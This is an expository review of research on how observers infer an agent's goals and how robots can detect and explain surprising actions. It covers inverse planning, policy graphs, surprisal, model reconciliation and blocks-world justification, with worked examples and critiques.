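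In the first experiment, 16 people watched animated dots move through mazes with three marked goals. They had been told that the dots were intelligent aliens. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it, and the quickest way to one of the goals was through the gap. When an alien walked around the wall instead, people rated that goal less likely. If the alien then turned towards the goal, they quickly changed their minds. The changing-goal model made the same judgements, because it inferred that the alien had switched destinations.

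In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at some earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw several routes that one alien had taken to the same destination, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

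| Model | Goal right now | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic does surprisingly well in the first experiment, mostly because an agent's latest move usually points towards its goal. But the more informative cases show that people take the whole path into account. In these cases, the last few moves fitted two goals equally well but the earlier route favoured one of them. People rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, whereas the heuristic's ratings for the two were about the same.

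The fixed-goal and subgoal models assign a single final goal to the whole path, so in the second experiment they had to give the same answer about every point along it. Their poor scores are therefore weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The scores do show that people looking back over an agent's behaviour readily conclude that it changed its mind.

In the third experiment, people who saw an alien repeatedly go out of its way to visit the same spot expected it to go there again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model explained each detour as a change of mind, so it had no basis for predicting another one at the same spot. Only the subgoal model could use the detours to predict the alien's path from a new starting place.

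These matches are very close, but they come from small groups of people looking at simple mazes. Participants knew the aliens were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, where the possible goals were. No single model did best throughout, so a researcher still has to know which kind of goal people will consider. The models also assume that the agent sees everything in the maze and never has a false belief, which makes them a mathematical version of Csibra and Gergely's teleological stance. Baker and colleagues sketch a more general version in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it can perceive, but do not test it here.

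### What the agent is willing to pay

The maze models include the cost of reaching a goal but not how much the agent wants it. Julian Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues included both in a theory they call the *naive utility calculus*. In this theory, people expect agents to maximise utility, which is the reward from reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there. An observer can then infer from an agent's choices both where it is going and how much it values its goals.

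For example, suppose a robot needs 2 units of effort to fetch a nearby box and 8 to fetch a distant one, and it always chooses the box whose value minus effort is higher. If it fetches the distant box, that box must be worth at least 6 more to it than the near one. If it fetches the near box, the observer learns much less, because the distant box could still be worth up to 6 more to the robot. Observers therefore learn more about an agent's goals from choices that take more effort.

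The man driving his friend to hospital took great risks, so an observer who thinks he is sane can infer that something at his destination mattered a great deal to him, even without knowing what it was. The same reasoning explains how an agent can abandon a goal it still wants to achieve. For example, a delivery robot with a low battery may turn back because reaching the office would now take too much energy.

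Infants seem to reason in a similar way. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes earlier research in which ten-month-olds judged how much an agent valued a goal by how steep a hill it was willing to climb to reach it. In *Dangerous Ground*, one-year-olds did the same with danger, which the experimenters represented by how far the agent could fall. The agent never fell, so the infants were responding to a fall that might have happened. They also looked longer when the agent took a dangerous action although a safer one was available. Liu and Spelke (2016) write that by age five, children interpret people's actions by assuming that people plan them to get the most utility, but that the origin of this ability is an open question.

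### Planners that make mistakes

In all of these models, β also has to account for mistakes. A low β means that the agent often fails to choose its best action, but its errors are random, and small errors are more common than large ones. This assumption is reasonable for a robot whose wheels slip, but not for a person who makes the same mistake every day.

Some researchers have modelled particular kinds of mistake. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman described agents that give too much weight to immediate pleasures, or that have false beliefs. One of their agents sets out for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation on the way. An observer who allowed only for random errors would conclude that the agent wanted doughnuts all along, but one using their model can infer that it preferred the café when it set out. In 2020, Tan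 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled agents that plan only a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Such an agent may run into a dead end while pursuing a sensible goal, but an observer using the model can still recognise the goal from the failed attempt.

An observer who believes that the agent never makes mistakes can rule out any goal that its behaviour doesn't serve. The more kinds of mistake the observer allows for, the fewer goals they can rule out.

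### Too many goals fit

Even without mistakes, an action rarely points to only one goal. Baker and colleagues mention a chef who sends a cook to fetch two eggs, which would help equally with a frittata or a soufflé. They also note that infinitely many goals can explain any observed behaviour. If someone takes a wandering route home, you can always suppose that she wanted to visit each place she passed, in that order. This explanation fits her route better than "she wanted to get home", which attributes the small detours to chance.

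The prior prevents observers from accepting such explanations. A goal with many parts is one of a huge number of equally complicated goals, so each starts with a very small probability. A complicated goal can overcome this disadvantage only if it makes the behaviour much more likely than a simpler goal would. Statisticians call this trade-off the *Bayesian Occam's razor*.

In the delivery example, the observer might consider whether the robot's goal is to stand on one particular floor tile down the side corridor. This goal would make the turn certain, but a delivery robot has no reason to stand on most tiles, so suppose the observer gives it a prior of 1 in 10,000. After the turn, its posterior is only about 0.001, compared with 0.76 for recharging.

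The observer should consider the tile a more likely goal if the robot keeps going there. Suppose its battery is full, which rules out recharging, and it makes the same kind of detour on three separate trips. Ordinary delivery was initially 9,000 times as likely to be the goal as reaching the tile. Each detour is 50 times as likely with the tile as the goal as with ordinary delivery, so after three detours, the tile is about 14 times as likely to be the goal.

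The participants in the maze experiment followed the same principle. They were more likely to infer a subgoal when the detour was longer, because a long detour is harder to attribute to chance. They also became more confident when several routes from different starting points passed through the same spot. They did not infer a subgoal when a wall blocked the direct route, because the wall explained the detour.

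However, priors are of limited help when two goals predict the same actions. "It wants to recharge" and "it wants to wait beside the charger" make the turn equally likely, so seeing the turn doesn't change their relative probabilities. Observers would have to see the robot dock, or change something about its situation, to tell these goals apart. The planner's formula has a similar ambiguity, since only the product of β and the value affects the agent's behaviour. A robot that assigned twice the value to its goal but had half the β would act the same way.

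Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018 that an agent that is good at pursuing a goal behaves just like one that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for achieving it. Neither description is much more complicated than the other, so observers can't rule one out by preferring the simpler explanation. They reject the second because they already assume that agents try to get what they want, which they could not have learned from watching the agent.

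### Counting what an agent usually does

Observers who can watch the same agent for a long time can count what it does instead of calculating what a rational agent would do. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to do this for opaque agents, whose inner workings the observer can't inspect. The same researchers' *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025) presents the method again with new examples.

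The observer describes each situation with a few simple facts, such as what the agent is holding and whether a pot is empty. The observer then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation and records which situation comes next. The result is a *policy graph*, whose points are situations and whose arrows give the probabilities of moving between them.

Next he proposes a *desire*, which in this method is just a hypothesis that the agent would want to take a particular action in a particular set of situations. For a cleaning robot, the desire to charge might be docking whenever its battery is low and the charger is close. The agent's *intention* to fulfil that desire, in a given situation, is the probability that it will end up doing so. To calculate this, you multiply the probability of each path from the present situation to one where the agent could fulfil the desire by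 the probability that it then takes the desired action, and add up the results. If the delivery robot goes from the junction to the charger 90% of the time, docks on 80% of those occasions, and has no other way of getting there, its intention to charge is 0.72 when it is at the junction.

Almost any desire has some small chance of coming true, so the observer also sets a *commitment threshold* and says that the agent intends something only if its probability is at least that high. The observer would say that the delivery robot intends to charge if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.8. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the threshold as a measure of how sceptical the observer is. Raising it makes the explanations more reliable, because they include fewer intentions that the agent won't carry out, but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

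They tried the method on agents that had learned to play Overcooked, a computer game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They built each graph from 1,500 games and tested desires such as serving soup and adding an onion to a pot. With the threshold at 0.5, the best result was for an agent in a kitchen where a counter separates the two cooks. It had an intention 77% of the time, and the expected rate of fulfilment was 91%. In a more cramped kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had an intention about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

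The 91% is less informative than it sounds because it averages probabilities from the graph itself, and the method discards every probability below 0.5, so the average could not have been lower than 0.5. An agent that pressed buttons at random also scored well on this measure, because it was sometimes in situations where random moves would probably fulfil a desire eventually. In the cramped kitchen, this was true less than 0.1% of the time. The share of behaviour that the desires explain, rather than this average, therefore distinguishes a purposeful agent from a random one.

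Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a borderline case in which an agent stands in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hand, and its intention to serve the soup is 0.505, barely above the threshold. This seems low, since the agent only has to pick up the soup and deliver it. The graph shows that its partner is near the dishes and often takes one too. The partner is then stuck holding a dish and stops cooking, so about half the time the first agent gives up and lets the partner serve the soup.

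To explain a single action, the method checks whether the action makes the agent more likely to fulfil one of its intentions. In this case, picking up the soup raises the probability of serving it by 0.08 on average. The method measures this increase against what the agent usually does in that situation. If the agent always picked up the soup there, the average increase would be zero even if the action was necessary, and the observer would have to rely on the method's other measures, such as the chance that the action leaves the agent no worse off.

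Unlike inverse planning, a policy graph needs no prior over goals and no assumption that the agent is rational. However, the observer still has to think of the right desire, and the graph requires a lot of past behaviour. It can explain little about an action the agent has never taken before, whereas inverse planning can explain a robot's first turn towards the charger if recharging is among the candidate goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the explanations useful.

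In one game, an agent that had soup ready to serve stopped just short of the serving area. It kept turning towards an onion on the counter and trying to pick it up, although its hands were full. This situation was not in the graph, so the graph gave no intention for it. The researchers themselves suggested that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear because its partner could pass it dishes only across the counter.

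## When an action surprises the observer

People start looking for an explanation when an action doesn't fit what they believed about the agent and its surroundings, including what the agent wants, what it knows, what its actions require and where things are. These beliefs make up the *observer's model*.

To explain itself, an agent has to work out what this model led the observer to expect. According to Stange and Kopp, a robot must first be able to reliably detect that a user wants an explanation.

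### Improbable actions

The simplest measure of surprise is the action's *surprisal*, −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the observer gave the action beforehand. An action with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each halving adds another bit. The delivery robot's turn away from the office had a probability of 0.095, so it scores about 3.4 bits. For an observer who doesn't know that the robot ever recharges, the probability is about 0.025 and the score is 5.3 bits. If someone then tells him that the robot is going to recharge, the turn has a probability of 0.9 and scores only 0.15 bits.

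A robot could explain any action that scores above some threshold, say 3 bits. But the score depends on what the robot assumes about the observer. Someone who thinks the robot is a poor navigator, with a β of 0.5 when delivering, would give the same turn a probability of 0.32, so it would score only 1.6 bits.

Surprisal is also misleading when many actions are equally good. A robot that takes one cup from a rack of 32 identical cups scores 5 bits whichever cup it takes, but nobody would ask why it chose that one. Subtracting the surprisal of the most likely action reduces the cup's score to zero, since no other cup was more likely, and leaves the delivery robot's turn with most of its score. A programmer still has to decide which details of an action the observer cares about, because "it turned left" is much more probable than "it turned left at 11:42 with its gripper half open".

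### Lists of expected next actions

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose that the robot store, for each action, a set of actions that the user expects next. This method needs no probabilities. For example, people expect a robot that opens a door to go through it. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks each pair of consecutive steps. If the second step isn't in the set for the first, the robot marks the second step for an explanation and adds it to the set, so it explains the same pair only once. A robot that starts with empty sets will explain every new pair, but a programmer can fill in the obvious ones. Each user can also have their own sets, since the person who asked for a clean kitchen knows why the robot is heading there, but someone else in the house may not.

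In this paper's dishwasher case, the owner expects the robot to fetch the cups first because the robot is nearer to the table. Instead, it goes to the dishwasher first, possibly because it can't open the door while holding something. Wang and colleagues don't count the steps, so the following plans are an illustration, with one cup and a robot that starts at neither the table nor the dishwasher.

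| Step | What the owner expects | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the table | Go to the dishwasher |
| 2 | Pick up the cup | Open the door |
| 3 | Go to the dishwasher | Go to the table |
| 4 | Open the door | Pick up the cup |
| 5 | Load the cup | Go to the dishwasher |
| 6 | | Load the cup |

Suppose the robot's sets contain exactly the pairs in the expected plan. It will then explain why it goes to the table after opening the door (step 3) and why it loads the cup as soon as it gets back (step 6). It won't explain step 1, which surprised its owner, because the published algorithm compares steps only within a plan and nothing comes before the first one. A programmer could fix this by treating the owner's order as the step before step 1.

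The sets also ignore the circumstances, which is harder to fix. Once the robot has explained why it goes to the dishwasher first, it will never explain this again, even when the door is already open and the trip is unnecessary. A robot that kept picking up a cup and putting it down would also have nothing to explain, as long as both pairs were on the list. Wang and colleagues built the method into a simulated household robot, but they haven't tested whether it picks the moments when people are actually surprised.

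### Comparing whole plans

Planning researchers compare the agent's whole plan with the plan the observer would have made. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines *explicability* as how close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a known goal. In one example, a robot takes a roundabout route because its outstretched arm might hit a wall. An observer who hasn't thought about the arm expects the robot to go straight to its goal.

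If the observer expects the cheapest plan, then the gap between expectation and action is a difference in cost, which is also the measure in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024):

apparent extra cost = cost of the agent's plan − cost of the best plan

Both costs are calculated using the observer's model. In the agent's model the difference is zero, because the agent has chosen the best plan it knows. If each action in the dishwasher case costs 1, the owner sees the robot take six actions when five seem enough, so the apparent extra cost is 1. A plan that the observer thinks cannot work has an infinite cost.

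This comparison handles the case where the list of next actions fails. If the door is already open, going to the dishwasher first adds an unnecessary step, no matter how often the robot has done it before.

Explicability differs from *legibility*, which means the agent's behaviour makes its goal clear, and from *predictability*, which means the observer can predict the agent's remaining actions. Once the robot has opened the dishwasher and set off for the table, its owner can probably predict the rest, but he may still wonder why it didn't go to the table first.

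Comparing plans is hard while the agent is still acting, because the observer has seen only the beginning of the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that actions that look wrong at first may make sense after a few more, and the reverse can also happen. An owner who sees the robot open the door and come back for the cup may work out the reason for himself.

The method also assumes that observers are excellent planners, as does nearly all the work in this area, according to Chakraborti and colleagues. Most people could find the five-step plan, but few could find the shortest route for a robot with twenty deliveries. Most wouldn't notice a route that was slightly too long, and the best route might well look strange to them.

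### The smallest correction that makes the plan look right

An agent can avoid surprising people by acting as they expect, or it can correct what they believe. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed *model reconciliation*, a method for choosing the corrections. They treat a model as a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action costs, requires and brings about. An explanation is a set of corrections to the observer's list. Each correction must bring that list closer to the agent's own, so the agent can't make up facts that suit it. The explanation is *complete* if no plan has a lower cost than the agent's in the corrected model.

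To find the smallest complete explanation, a program starts from the observer's model and tries single corrections, then combinations of two, and so on. It recomputes the best plan each time and stops once the agent's plan is at least as good as any other.

In the dishwasher case, one correction is enough: the door opens only if the robot's hands are empty. The five-step plan now fails at step 4, because the robot arrives holding a cup. To carry the cup first, it would have to go to the table, pick up the cup, go to the dishwasher, put the cup down, open the door, pick the cup up again and load it, which takes seven steps. The robot's own plan takes six. When all actions count equally, a plan is optimal if no shorter one exists. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses this test to check explanations. No plan shorter than six steps works here, because the robot must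 either make an extra trip to open the door or put the cup down and pick it up again.

The explanation "The door was shut" fails this test. The owner already expected the robot to open the door at step 4. The shut door explains why the robot has to open it, but not why it does so before fetching the cup. The robot opens the door first because it needs empty hands to do so.

The answer also depends on the cost of each action. The robot's plan takes three trips across the kitchen and three other actions, while carrying the cup first and putting it down beside the dishwasher takes two trips and five other actions. If a trip costs more than twice as much as each of the other actions, the second plan has the lower total cost, and the need for empty hands no longer justifies what the robot did. Another reason, such as a lack of space on the counter, would have to justify it.

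If the robot instead starts at the table, it needs six steps whether it opens the door first or carries the cup first. The explanation would still count as complete, because the robot's plan is tied for best, but the owner wouldn't learn from it why the robot didn't just put the cup down.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) makes explicit that corrections can concern goals as well as preconditions. Adding "keep the battery charged" to the delivery robot's goals could make its detour the best plan, just as adding a precondition does for the trip to the dishwasher. The same paper considers a compromise in which the agent accepts a slightly worse plan because it needs less explaining. This compromise isn't always possible. The dishwasher robot, for example, can't do what its owner expects, and the seven-step plan would look even worse to him than the six-step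 one.

The smallest explanation of an action may stop working once the observer learns more about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. To an observer who knows none of this, tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step, and the smallest explanation is that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in. If she later learns that the torso must also be low, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate step for that, and the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation, that moving requires a low torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it, would still justify the plan whatever else she learned about the robot.

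Chakraborti and colleagues tested their programs by deleting rules at random from the observer's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough. In delivery-planning problems with five differences, four or five were needed. The search also slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

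### Wrong guesses about the observer

In these tests, the program received the observer's model, written in the same planning language as the robot's own, but a robot in a kitchen has to guess the observer's model. Some researchers have tried to learn such models from people's feedback on robots' behaviour. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will suit a particular person, because people's expectations about tasks differ so much.

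If the robot wrongly assumes that its owner knows it needs empty hands, it will calculate that its plan already looks best to him and say nothing. If it wrongly assumes he doesn't know, it will tell him something he already knows. The robot makes a similar guess whenever it adds a pair to a list of next actions, because the owner may not have been listening to the explanation.

A wrong guess about what the owner knows can also lead to an unhelpful explanation. Suppose he thinks the door is open, so he expects the robot to fetch the cup and load it in four steps. If the robot tells him only that it needs empty hands to open the door, he will still expect the same plan, because that plan doesn't involve opening the door. If he learns only that the door is shut, he will expect the five-step plan. He needs both facts, but a robot that thinks he knows the door is shut will mention only its hands.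 In practice he would probably infer from "I can't open the door with my hands full" that the door is shut, but the formal method doesn't account for this inference.

The explanation may not address the owner's concern if the robot is wrong about which goal he has in mind. Suppose guests are about to arrive and he thinks the robot is clearing the table for them. The plan he expects takes the cup off the table at step 2, but the robot's plan does so at step 4. Telling him that six steps is the fastest way to load a dishwasher doesn't justify the delay, because he wants the table cleared.

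### When people want an explanation

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of a robot with users. In some the robot succeeded, and in others it made an error, was uncertain, couldn't do what the user asked, did something inefficiently, broke a social norm or met an unforeseen obstacle. For example, it drove between two people who were talking, and they had to step back. Participants rated possible robot responses, such as apologising, asking for help, explaining why it acted that way, or carrying on without comment. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except ordinary success. The researchers found no significant link between people's preferences and their general attitude to robots.

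Many of these situations were failures as well as surprises, so the results don't show whether the failure or the surprise made people want an explanation. The inefficient robots, which eventually reached their goal, are closest to the dishwasher case. Wang and colleagues asked about surprise directly, and the odds that someone wanted an explanation more than tripled with each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise.

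People may want an explanation even when a robot's movements give a hint. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was, unknown to them, slightly out of reach. The experimenters tested six versions, varying how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head. Participants thought it should explain itself in all six. When it kept moving its arm, they asked what it was trying to do, and when it shook its head without moving its arm, they asked why it had disobeyed.

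A robot could use a language model to predict what people will find puzzling. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, tried this with GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have since surpassed. GPT-4 rated whether the robot should explain why it acted as it did, based on written descriptions of the 16 videos, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.81. Its surprise ratings for various robot actions correlated at 0.86 with those collected by de Graaf and Malle. It was much worse at predicting which actions people find more surprising from a robot than from a human, with a correlation of 0.03.

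When GPT-4 received frames from the videos instead of descriptions, its average correlation with people's preferred responses fell from 0.82 to 0.57. It described only half of the videos correctly. In the videos of inefficient behaviour, it reported that the robot had succeeded and missed the inefficiency. It also rated announcing what was happening or what came next about 1.8 points higher on a five-point scale than the participants did.

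### Surprise as difficulty in explaining

Surprisal, lists of next actions and plan comparison all measure how far an action departs from what the observer expected. Foster and Keane think surprise depends mainly on how much mental work it takes to explain what happened, which these methods don't measure. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, they propose that people's sense of surprise is an estimate of that work, an idea they had also tested in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do…* (2013).

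In one experiment, 40 students read 16 short stories with surprising endings and rated how surprised they would be, from 1 to 7. Some endings had familiar explanations, such as when Louise goes shopping and finds that she has lost her wallet. Others were harder to explain, such as when Bob storms into his boss's office to resign and gives him a hug. The average rating was 3.74 for endings with familiar explanations and 5.19 for those that were harder to explain.

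A second experiment with 40 students added a partial explanation to half of the participants' stories, such as that Louise's handbag was open or that Bob's boss had offered him a promotion. This reduced the average rating from 4.41 to 2.90, with a larger effect on the stories that were harder to explain. Students also took about a second longer to judge those stories, which fits the idea that they were working harder.

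Improbable events are often hard to explain, so the two theories are difficult to tell apart. Foster and Keane rely on earlier data from *Making sense of surprise* (Maguire, Maguire and Keane, 2011), in which separate groups rated the endings for surprise and for probability. Less probable endings were more surprising, with a correlation of −0.52. The contrast between probabilities, which is similar to the correction for the rack of cups, did not significantly predict surprise (0.30).

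Foster and Keane discount the −0.52 because people could hardly have considered a hug in advance. They add that judging how surprising an ending is may change how probable it seems, but this is less convincing, since the people who estimated the probabilities hadn't rated the surprise. Their objection counts against the idea that people calculate surprisal beforehand, but a robot could still use probability as a rough guide. A partial explanation also makes the ending more probable, as Foster and Keane accept, so surprisal can account for the result with partial explanations too.

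The theories differ more clearly when two actions are equally improbable. Suppose the delivery robot is as unlikely to go to its charger as to stop in front of a mirror. Both actions have the same surprisal, but most people can explain the trip to the charger at once and would struggle to explain the stop at the mirror. If Foster and Keane are right, the robot should explain only the stop at the mirror.

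In their second experiment, they also found that a partial explanation makes people think of fewer alternatives. Afterwards, the students wrote down as many explanations for each ending as they could. Those with a partial explanation were asked for alternatives to it and gave 1.58 on average, compared with 2.21 for the others. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the first group couldn't count the explanation they already had. But 35% of the students who didn't know that Louise's handbag was open suggested that she had dropped the wallet before it got into the bag, and none of those who knew did so.

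## Finding the goal or precondition that justifies the action

An outside observer who notices a surprising action still has to look for a goal that it served, judging by what the agent did next. An agent that explains itself can look up the reason in its own plans, if its designers made it keep them. Researchers have written algorithms for both cases.

### Learning what the agent wants by watching

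*Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that observes an agent, identifies its puzzling actions and searches for a reason for each. The idea comes from Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes how the parts of a text relate to one another. The word "although" expresses one of these relations, *concession*. "Although block A was already on block B, the robot took it off" conveys surprise, and "because it had to move B" would justify the action.

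The program starts with no information about the agent's goals or surroundings. For each state of the world, it records the true facts, such as "A is on B", and which action leads to the next state. To find the goals, it uses a method from an earlier paper, *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015). The method assumes that each run ends when the agent has achieved its goals, so it takes as the goals the facts that are true at the end of every run, leaving out those that are always true.

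This method can mistake a side effect for a goal. In the researchers' test, a robot had to build a stack with A on B and B on C. Nothing was on top of A at the end of any run, so the program inferred that keeping A clear was also one of the robot's goals. Botelho and colleagues accept that an agent may not have the goals the program ascribes to it, and claim only that its behaviour is consistent with having them.

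### Four principles and how well a state satisfies them

An *ideality principle* is something that the agent's behaviour ought to satisfy. Botelho and colleagues propose four kinds:

- **Desired:** a fact is one of the agent's goals, so it should be true at some point.
- **Undesired:** a fact would prevent something the agent wants, so it should never be true.
- **Mandatory:** a fact is not a goal, but the agent can't reach its goals unless the fact is true at some point.
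- **Must precede:** one fact has to become true before another, unless both were true from the start.

The program then grades how well each state satisfies each principle. The best grade is *fulfilled*. A principle is *not fulfilled* if the state doesn't satisfy it but a later one still could, and *prevented* if no later state can. Smashing an egg, for example, prevents the goal of keeping it intact. Another grade, *indifferent*, falls between fulfilled and not fulfilled and applies only to orders of events. If B should be on C before A is on B, then a state in which A is not on B is usually indifferent, because the order doesn't matter yet.

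The program learns which facts prevent others by looking for pairs where the second fact never came after the first in any run. It then tries to plan a way from the first to the second using the agent's own actions. If it succeeds, it discards the pair, because the agent could have reached the second fact but never chose to.

### The rules for surprise and justification

In this system, an action is perplexing if it lowers the grade of some principle. The program checks for three kinds of loss:

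- The principle goes from fulfilled to not fulfilled, for example when the agent undoes a goal it had reached.
- An order goes from indifferent to not fulfilled, because the agent has done things in the wrong order.
- The principle becomes prevented when it wasn't before.

Botelho and colleagues call this rule *Although/4* because its output has four parts: the facts that show the grade before the action, the action, the state it led to, and the facts that show the grade afterwards. *Although/5* adds a fifth part, the justification. This consists of a second principle and the sequence of actions by which the agent fulfilled it. The second principle justifies the action only if it meets four conditions:

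1. It is at least as important to the agent as the principle that the action set back.
2. It was not fulfilled when the agent acted.
3. The action is the first step in a shortest possible sequence of actions that fulfils it.
4. The agent went on to carry out that same sequence.

The first condition stops a trivial goal from justifying the loss of an important one. The second excludes goals that the agent had already reached. Botelho and colleagues defend the third by arguing that an agent whose action wasn't part of a shortest sequence could have done something else and might have avoided the harm. The fourth excludes goals that the action would have helped achieve but that the agent didn't go on to pursue in that way.

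To check the third condition, the program runs a planner from the state in which the agent acted. It considers only sequences no longer than the rest of the agent's run.

### Three blocks, four moves

The robot in the test moves one block at a time. It can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it down only in a clear place. The table has room for four blocks side by side. In the example that Botelho and colleagues discuss, block A starts on top of block C, and block B is by itself on the table. The robot makes four moves, and the results table gives each principle's grade after each move.

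| Move | Goal: A on B | Goal: B on C | Order: B on C before A on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Indifferent |
| 1. A from C to B | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Not fulfilled |
| 2. A from B to the table | Not fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Indifferent |
| 3. B from the table to C | Not fulfilled | Fulfilled | Indifferent |
| 4. A from the table to B | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

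The first move, which Botelho and colleagues call "absolutely misplaced", is perplexing because it puts A on B too early, and the program finds no justification for it. The move achieves the goal of having A on B, but the researchers ranked goals below orders, so this goal can't justify breaking the order. The order can't justify the move either. From the starting position, the robot could have stacked the blocks in the right order in three moves, by putting A on the table, then B on C, then A on B. No three-move solution begins by putting A on B.

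The second move is perplexing because the robot gives up a goal it has just reached. This time the program finds two justifications. The first is the goal of having B on C, which is as important as the goal the robot gave up. The quickest way to achieve it is to take A off B and then put B on C, which is what the robot does. The second justification is the order, which ranks higher. The quickest way to satisfy it takes three moves, which are the three the robot makes. The goal of having A on B can't justify the second move because A was already on B.

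The third and fourth moves don't lower any of the grades, so they need no explanation. The robot therefore has good reasons for the move that looks most like a mistake, though it would not have needed that move if it had started better. The program evaluates each action from the state in which the agent took it, so an earlier mistake doesn't count against a sensible correction.

### An order is not a precondition

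The program learns the order by comparing many runs and looking for pairs of facts where the first comes before the second in every run that contains both. The word "must" is a little misleading, since the robot in the example breaks the order and still finishes the stack. The order counts as fulfilled only if A is on B and, in some earlier state, B was on C and A was not yet on B.

The definition excludes ordinary preconditions. B has to be clear before the robot can put A on it, but the program doesn't count this as an order, because it is a precondition of the move itself. The robot can put A on B whether or not B is on C, as it does in its first move. The order arises because both facts must be true at the end and the robot can't move B while A is on top of it.

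The same definition would exclude the shut dishwasher door, because an open door is a precondition for loading a cup. In any case, going to the dishwasher doesn't undo any goal, so the program wouldn't classify the trip as perplexing.

Preconditions affect the program's answers because the planner has to satisfy them. Taking A off B is the first step towards getting B onto C only because B can't move with A on top. The program's output gives the goal and the two moves but leaves out this connection. A person would probably say, "It had to clear B before it could move B."

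The earlier paper has a way to fill this gap. For each action, its program records which effects were goals and which were preconditions for a later action. For the second move, the record would show that B was clear, which the robot needed for its third move. An explanation that combined this record with the justifying goal would be closer to what people say.

### What the test shows

Botelho and colleagues had the robot build the stack from all 120 possible starting positions: 24 with every block on the table, 72 with one block on another and the third by itself, and 24 with all three in a stack. They report that the program correctly described every perplexing action. "Correctly" means according to the definitions above, since they didn't ask people which moves seemed odd or which justifications made sense.

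The program learns the goals and orders for itself, but the researchers told it which kinds of fact to treat as principles. The test used only goals and orders, so it didn't show whether undesired or mandatory facts would lead to sensible explanations. The researchers also ranked the principles arbitrarily. Nothing in the blocks world prevents anything else, so they had to add artificial facts to check that the program could learn about prevention.

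The program also depends on every run being successful. Since it counts something as a goal only if it is true at the end of every run, a single run that ended with A on the table would remove "A on B" from the list. The program has access to every relevant fact, and each action always has the same effects. Botelho and colleagues consider the most serious limits to be that every run has to succeed and that the program needs runs from every possible starting position before it can explain anything. Few household robots could meet the second requirement, because a kitchen can be in too many states.

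The program also misses some surprising actions. The robot sometimes moved A from one place on the table to another, which got it no closer to finishing the stack. Most people would wonder why, but the program wouldn't flag the move because it neither undoes a goal nor breaks the order in the example. Comparing the robot's plan with the shortest one would reveal the wasted move.

### Sensible agents that waste a step

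The requirement that the agent carry out a shortest sequence is very strict. Suppose the robot takes A off B, moves A to another place on the table, and then puts B on C and A back on B. Taking A off B was still necessary, but the robot used three moves to get B onto C when two would have been enough, and four to satisfy the order instead of three. Both justifications fail, so the program finds no reason for taking A off B.

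If the robot instead wastes the same move after putting B on C, the goal of having B on C still justifies taking A off, because the robot reached that goal in two moves. The order no longer justifies it, because the robot took four moves to satisfy the order. So whether an action has a justification can depend on a later mistake by the agent. By this standard, a driver who ran a red light on the way to hospital would lose his justification if he later missed a turn.

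One remedy is to ask only whether the action brought the agent closer to a goal that it later reached. Taking A off leaves the robot one move away from having B on C instead of two, whatever it does next. This test would accept both wasteful robots, but it would also accept more coincidences, since an agent might later reach a goal for reasons unrelated to the action.

Another remedy is to make the judgement a matter of degree, as inverse planning does. With β at 2 and two routes that differ by one step, an agent takes the longer route about 12% of the time. A small inefficiency would then count against a proposed goal without ruling it out.

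Even a perfectly efficient agent can fail the test if it pursues several goals at once. Suppose a kitchen robot has put the tray away, which is one of its goals, and then takes it out again to carry eight cups to the dishwasher. The program treats getting each cup into the dishwasher as a separate goal, and the shortest way to load any one cup is to carry it by hand, so no single goal justifies taking out the tray, even though using it saves many trips. A programmer could fix this by adding "all eight cups are in the dishwasher" as a goal, but would have to know in advance which goals the agent pursues together.

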